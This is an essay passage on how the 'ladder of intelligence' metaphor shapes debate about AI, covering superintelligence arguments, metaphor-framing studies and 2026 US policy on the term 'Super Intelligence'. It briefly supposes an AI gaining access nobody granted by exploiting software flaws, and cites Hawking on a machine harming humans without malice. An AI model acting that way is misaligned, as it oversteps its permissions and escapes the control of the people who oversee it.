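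Yudkowsky had described almost the same line in 2008, with Einstein in Witten's place, to explain why progress in AI might look like a sudden jump. People think of everything below a dull human as simply dumb, so they might notice little as machines passed the mouse and the chimpanzee, then see them go from idiot to beyond Einstein in perhaps a month.

Both lines are useful illustrations of the hypothesis that the human range is narrow, but they aren't evidence for it. Part of Bostrom's version has already turned out to be wrong. He described mouse-level AI as able to get around a cluttered environment as well as a mouse. Language models were writing passable university essays before robots could get around that well, so AI did not reach the points on his line in the order he drew them.

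Stephen Hawking compared people to ants in 2015. The manager of a hydroelectric project doesn't hate ants, he wrote, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". His point was that a machine could destroy us without malice. This requires only that the machine can harm us, that we can't stop it and that it doesn't care about us, so the argument doesn't depend on ranking humans and machines on one scale of intelligence.

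Comparing humans facing a superintelligence to ants facing humans is misleading if the comparison is read as a ladder, because a species on a lower rung doesn't necessarily fare worse. Some 20 quadrillion ants are alive, though they rank far below us on any such ladder, while chimpanzees, which rank just below us, are endangered. The comparison also overlooks that developers have at least some influence over what their machines try to do, whereas ants had no part in designing people.

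In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He expected another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 by 2027. The vertical axis of his graph showed effective compute, a real quantity that measures the computing power developers put into a model, adjusted for better algorithms. The school grades were his informal labels for the models' abilities, and he called the comparison highly imperfect. GPT-2 could write grammatical paragraphs that no preschooler could, but it had trouble counting to five.

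In *Golem XIV*, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a ladder of minds with gaps in it. A supercomputer built for the US military loses interest in war and lectures people on their place in nature. According to Palm's *GOLEMA XIV prognoza rozwoju ludzkiej cywilizacji a typologia osobliwości technologicznych* (2023), it predicts that humanity will lose its leading role to a higher intelligence, either a machine or a transformed version of ourselves. In another lecture, it says that minds lie in zones separated by barriers. A mind that crosses a barrier may no longer be able to explain itself to those below, and may fall silent.

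Lem's zones make it easy to imagine a mind that we couldn't understand, but Palm notes that we should still be able to predict some things about such a mind as long as it can't change the laws of physics. Similarly, a beginner playing a chess champion can predict who will win without being able to predict the champion's moves.

*Singularity Levels*, an entry in the encyclopedia of the online science-fiction project Orion's Arm, assigns numbers to zones like Lem's. A mind at level SI:1 works thousands of times faster than a person, and SI:2 stands to SI:1 as SI:1 stands to us. The levels continue to SI:6 and perhaps beyond, and minds at SI:6 run on thousands of giant computers. According to the entry, each level is inconceivable to those below it and nobody can meaningfully validate a rating, yet the scale includes fractional levels such as 1.1 and 1.2. This is harmless in fiction, but it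 shows how easily a numbered scale can lead people to think something has been measured when nobody can measure it.

### Reading order as distance

A line drawn to rank minds also shows distances between them, even if the person who drew it meant to show only their order. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently doubted that humanity could control a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The phrase "1000x smarter" would require a ratio scale of intelligence, but the warning would be just as strong if Wang had said only that the system would surpass humans in every field, which makes sense without a scale.

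The spacing on Yudkowsky's line depends on what we measure. A mouse's brain weighs about 0.4 grams, a chimpanzee's nearly 400 and an average adult human's about 1,350. Einstein's weighed 1,230. By brain weight, the two humans are close together and the animals are far below, much as Yudkowsky drew them. But if we count scientific publications, the mouse, the chimpanzee and the average adult score zero, and Einstein scores about 300.

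Yudkowsky placed the village idiot and Einstein close together because all humans have brains of nearly the same design. This is a good reason to think the two differ little in engineering terms. But as Davis objected to Bostrom, a small gap may still take a long time to cross, and chess programs have advanced at very different speeds. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack played tournament chess at the level of a club amateur, and it took another thirty years for Deep Blue to beat the world champion. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random play and within four hours overtook the leading chess program, which was already far better than any human.

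Even people who accept the ladder disagree about how fast machines will climb it. In his essay on The Technium, Kelly reports asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI improves exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI improves by levels, and that each new level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. If so, exponential growth in effort would produce a steady climb, whereas Yudkowsky thought a leap was possible. As with the y-axis of benchmark scores, knowing the order of the rungs doesn't tell anyone how far apart they are.

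### Expecting a stop at human level

In a TED talk, Bostrom compared AI progress to a train that "doesn't stop at Humanville Station", to correct people who expect AI to reach human level and stay there. The train still passes through the station, so the image suggests that there will be a moment when a machine is as intelligent as a person.

Schneider expects no such moment. Computers have so far overtaken people at one ability at a time: arithmetic in the 1940s, chess in 1997 and Go in 2016.

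People planning for advanced AI need dates, and a threshold can provide one. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) compares several. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed asking a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within a few months, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed sending one into an ordinary American home to make coffee. Each threshold marks a definite event, but a machine could pass the investment test years before the coffee test. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that choosing a threshold partly means choosing which work matters.

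### Judging a mind by one feat or one failure

The ladder metaphor makes a single feat seem to show how intelligent a system is overall. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that the model had scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. A later analysis put its score near the middle of those who passed. People who pass the exam can usually also remember past conversations and cite real cases, but GPT-4 had no memory of past conversations unless someone supplied it, and it sometimes invented cases.

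Failures mislead in the same way. In 2024 people mocked language models for saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. An adult who made that mistake probably couldn't write working software, but the models could. They process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which partly hides spelling from them.

These inferences are sometimes sound. Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly among AI models, so a model that leads on one is likely to do well on others. But it is a mistake to assume that abilities go together in machines the same way they do in people. A single failure can also matter a great deal to a particular user. For example, a company that needs software to count correctly has good reason to reject a model that can't, however well it writes.

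### From capability to power

The argument that a more intelligent system would also be more powerful is missing a premise. Einstein helped to alert President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb, but the US Army denied him the security clearance he would have needed to work on one. Lem's computer, by contrast, could have been a supreme strategist but refused the job.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

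1. Humans became powerful mainly by using technology, not by acquiring better brains.
2. People can use AI as another such technology, so a fair comparison is between a machine and people with their tools.
3. How much power an AI system has depends on what people allow it to control.
4. So safety depends on limiting and supervising the power of AI systems, more than on where they rank in intelligence.

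Over human history, tools have changed far more than brains. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that human intelligence can't be coherently placed on a spectrum, because people can add other intelligences to their own.

But a system can use its capabilities to gain power. One good at finding software flaws could gain access that nobody gave it, and one good at business could earn money and buy what it needed. People also tend to hand over control to systems that perform well. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that defenders will have AI too. The disagreement is then about whether people with tools can keep up with machines that use the same tools, which can't be settled by ranking their intelligence.

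### From capability to worth and the right to rule

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave argues that people have long used claims about intelligence to justify domination. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics* that people who can plan are natural masters, and that those fit only to carry out the plans with their bodies are natural slaves. Colonial powers later claimed a right to govern peoples they considered less rational. In the twentieth-century United States, officials used intelligence tests to help select people for forced sterilisation, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1927.

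Cave suggests that this history of equating intelligence with dominance encourages people to fear AI. Someone who believes that the most intelligent should rule will find a superintelligent machine especially threatening, because by the same logic it would be entitled to rule him.

This may explain part of the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is unreasonable. People can fear a burglar without believing that his strength entitles him to their belongings. Hawking's ant comparison also makes sense as a prediction about what a machine might do, without implying that the machine would be justified.

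It is hard to keep judgements of worth out of the word "intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call it a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, like "health". People who call someone unintelligent are rarely just reporting test results. A ladder makes this worse because "higher" is also a word of praise. In the fictional setting Orion's Arm, for example, minds at level SI:1 are fast problem-solvers, while those at the top of the scale are called "AI Gods".

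### Whether metaphors change judgement

The best-known experiments on whether metaphors change people's conclusions are about crime. Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky (2011) asked people to read a short report on crime in a fictional city and suggest what to do about it. Half read that crime was a beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The rest of the report, including the statistics, was the same. In the first experiment, 74 per cent of those who read about a beast proposed more enforcement, such as more police, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. Only 15 of the 485 participants mentioned the metaphor when asked what had influenced them.

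Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers (2014) ran four follow-up experiments and found no such effect. They added a version of the report with no metaphor, and in two experiments they also asked people for their views before reading. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first study. They adjusted their materials to allow for this and found the effect again.

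A 2019 meta-analysis by Britta Brugman, Burgers and Barbara Vis combined experiments on political metaphors, with more than 30,000 participants in total. Burgers had also worked on the failed replication, so he had no obvious stake in finding an effect. Changing individual words had a small effect on people's beliefs and none on their attitudes. Metaphors that shaped the reasoning of a whole message had larger effects on both beliefs and attitudes. A ladder of intelligence often shapes a whole message in this way, since a writer who uses one may go on to argue about how fast machines will climb it and what is at the top.

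Pranav Khadpe and colleagues (2020) told 260 people that they would be working with an AI agent, which was secretly a human operator. They described the agent with metaphors that suggested different levels of competence, such as a toddler or a trained professional. The operators didn't know which metaphor each person had seen. People rated the agent more highly afterwards if the metaphor had suggested low competence, presumably because the agent then exceeded their expectations. Before trying an agent, though, people were more attracted to one whose metaphor suggested high competence.

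These results suggest that Aschenbrenner's comparisons of models to schoolchildren could affect how people judge a model, perhaps making a "preschooler" seem impressive and a "high-schooler" disappointing. But none of these experiments compared a ladder of intelligence with another way of presenting the same facts. Researchers could test this directly by showing one group intelligence as a single line and another group a profile of separate abilities, then asking both when they expect superintelligence and how dangerous they think it would be.

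### Which things researchers call intelligent

Researchers don't agree on where current AI belongs either. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 303 researchers in fields such as language processing, machine learning and neuroscience, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. Only 29 per cent agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent, and about 40 per cent expected future systems of a similar kind to be. About 77 per cent of senior researchers said current systems were not intelligent, while 56 per cent of students thought they were.

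The survey also asked which of several things people would call intelligent. Almost everybody chose humans. Cats and ants got more votes than any artificial system. Chatbots based on language models got more votes than amoebas, and agents that could act on their own got slightly fewer than chatbots.

This ladder-like order shows how many researchers were willing to call each entry intelligent, not how able each entry is. If everyone thought ants were slightly intelligent and only a minority thought chatbots were brilliant, ants would still come first. Højer and colleagues asked for yes-or-no answers partly because some researchers reject the idea that intelligence comes in degrees. Several respondents objected to that format, and one called ranking people and other beings by intelligence "abhorrent".

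More than 80 per cent of respondents considered generalisation, adaptability and reasoning relevant to intelligence, yet 62 per cent thought no existing test measures intelligence adequately. They judged the AI systems of two years ago and might judge newer ones more favourably.

### "Superintelligence" in law

The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". This applies the name of the ladder's top rung to AI of every kind. A week before the order, Croxton pointed out in *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) that the term already had a technical meaning.

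According to Giella, the order defines Super Intelligence as "technologies and systems encompassed by the term 'artificial intelligence'" in an existing statute. The statute covers any "machine-based system that can, for a given set of human-defined objectives," produce predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". A spam filter fits this definition because somebody gives it an objective and it decides which messages reach an inbox, and Deep Blue would fit it too.

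The order justifies the name by what "today's frontier systems" can do, but applies it to every system in the category, including those that may lack these abilities. The order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, so a defender could say that the name is only a label and does no legal harm. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, so the label could eventually enter the law.

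Some politicians have refused to adopt the term. Giella reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu said that Congress would use the new term only for a leading language model that has reached or is close to "the high bar of super intelligence". He keeps the older meaning but doesn't say how high the bar is.

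The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced the same month by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, uses "superintelligence" for something to be prevented. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one of the "precursor" traits it lists. It has not become law. The magazine *Reason* objected in "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (November 2026) that the bill would cover systems already in use.

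Listing traits is a sensible way for a law to avoid the problems of a scale, because an inspector can look for a particular ability without deciding how intelligent a system is overall. But the list is hard to draft, since a broadly worded trait will cover ordinary products and a narrow one may miss a dangerous system with an unfamiliar mix of abilities. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. That ban targets the process I. J. Good feared, and nobody has to decide when a machine has become superintelligent.

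On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government promises to "lead the world in Super Intelligence", while Sanders promises to ban superintelligence. Voters could easily think they are arguing about the same machines, but the order's definition, which is broad enough to cover spam filters, doesn't apply to the bill.
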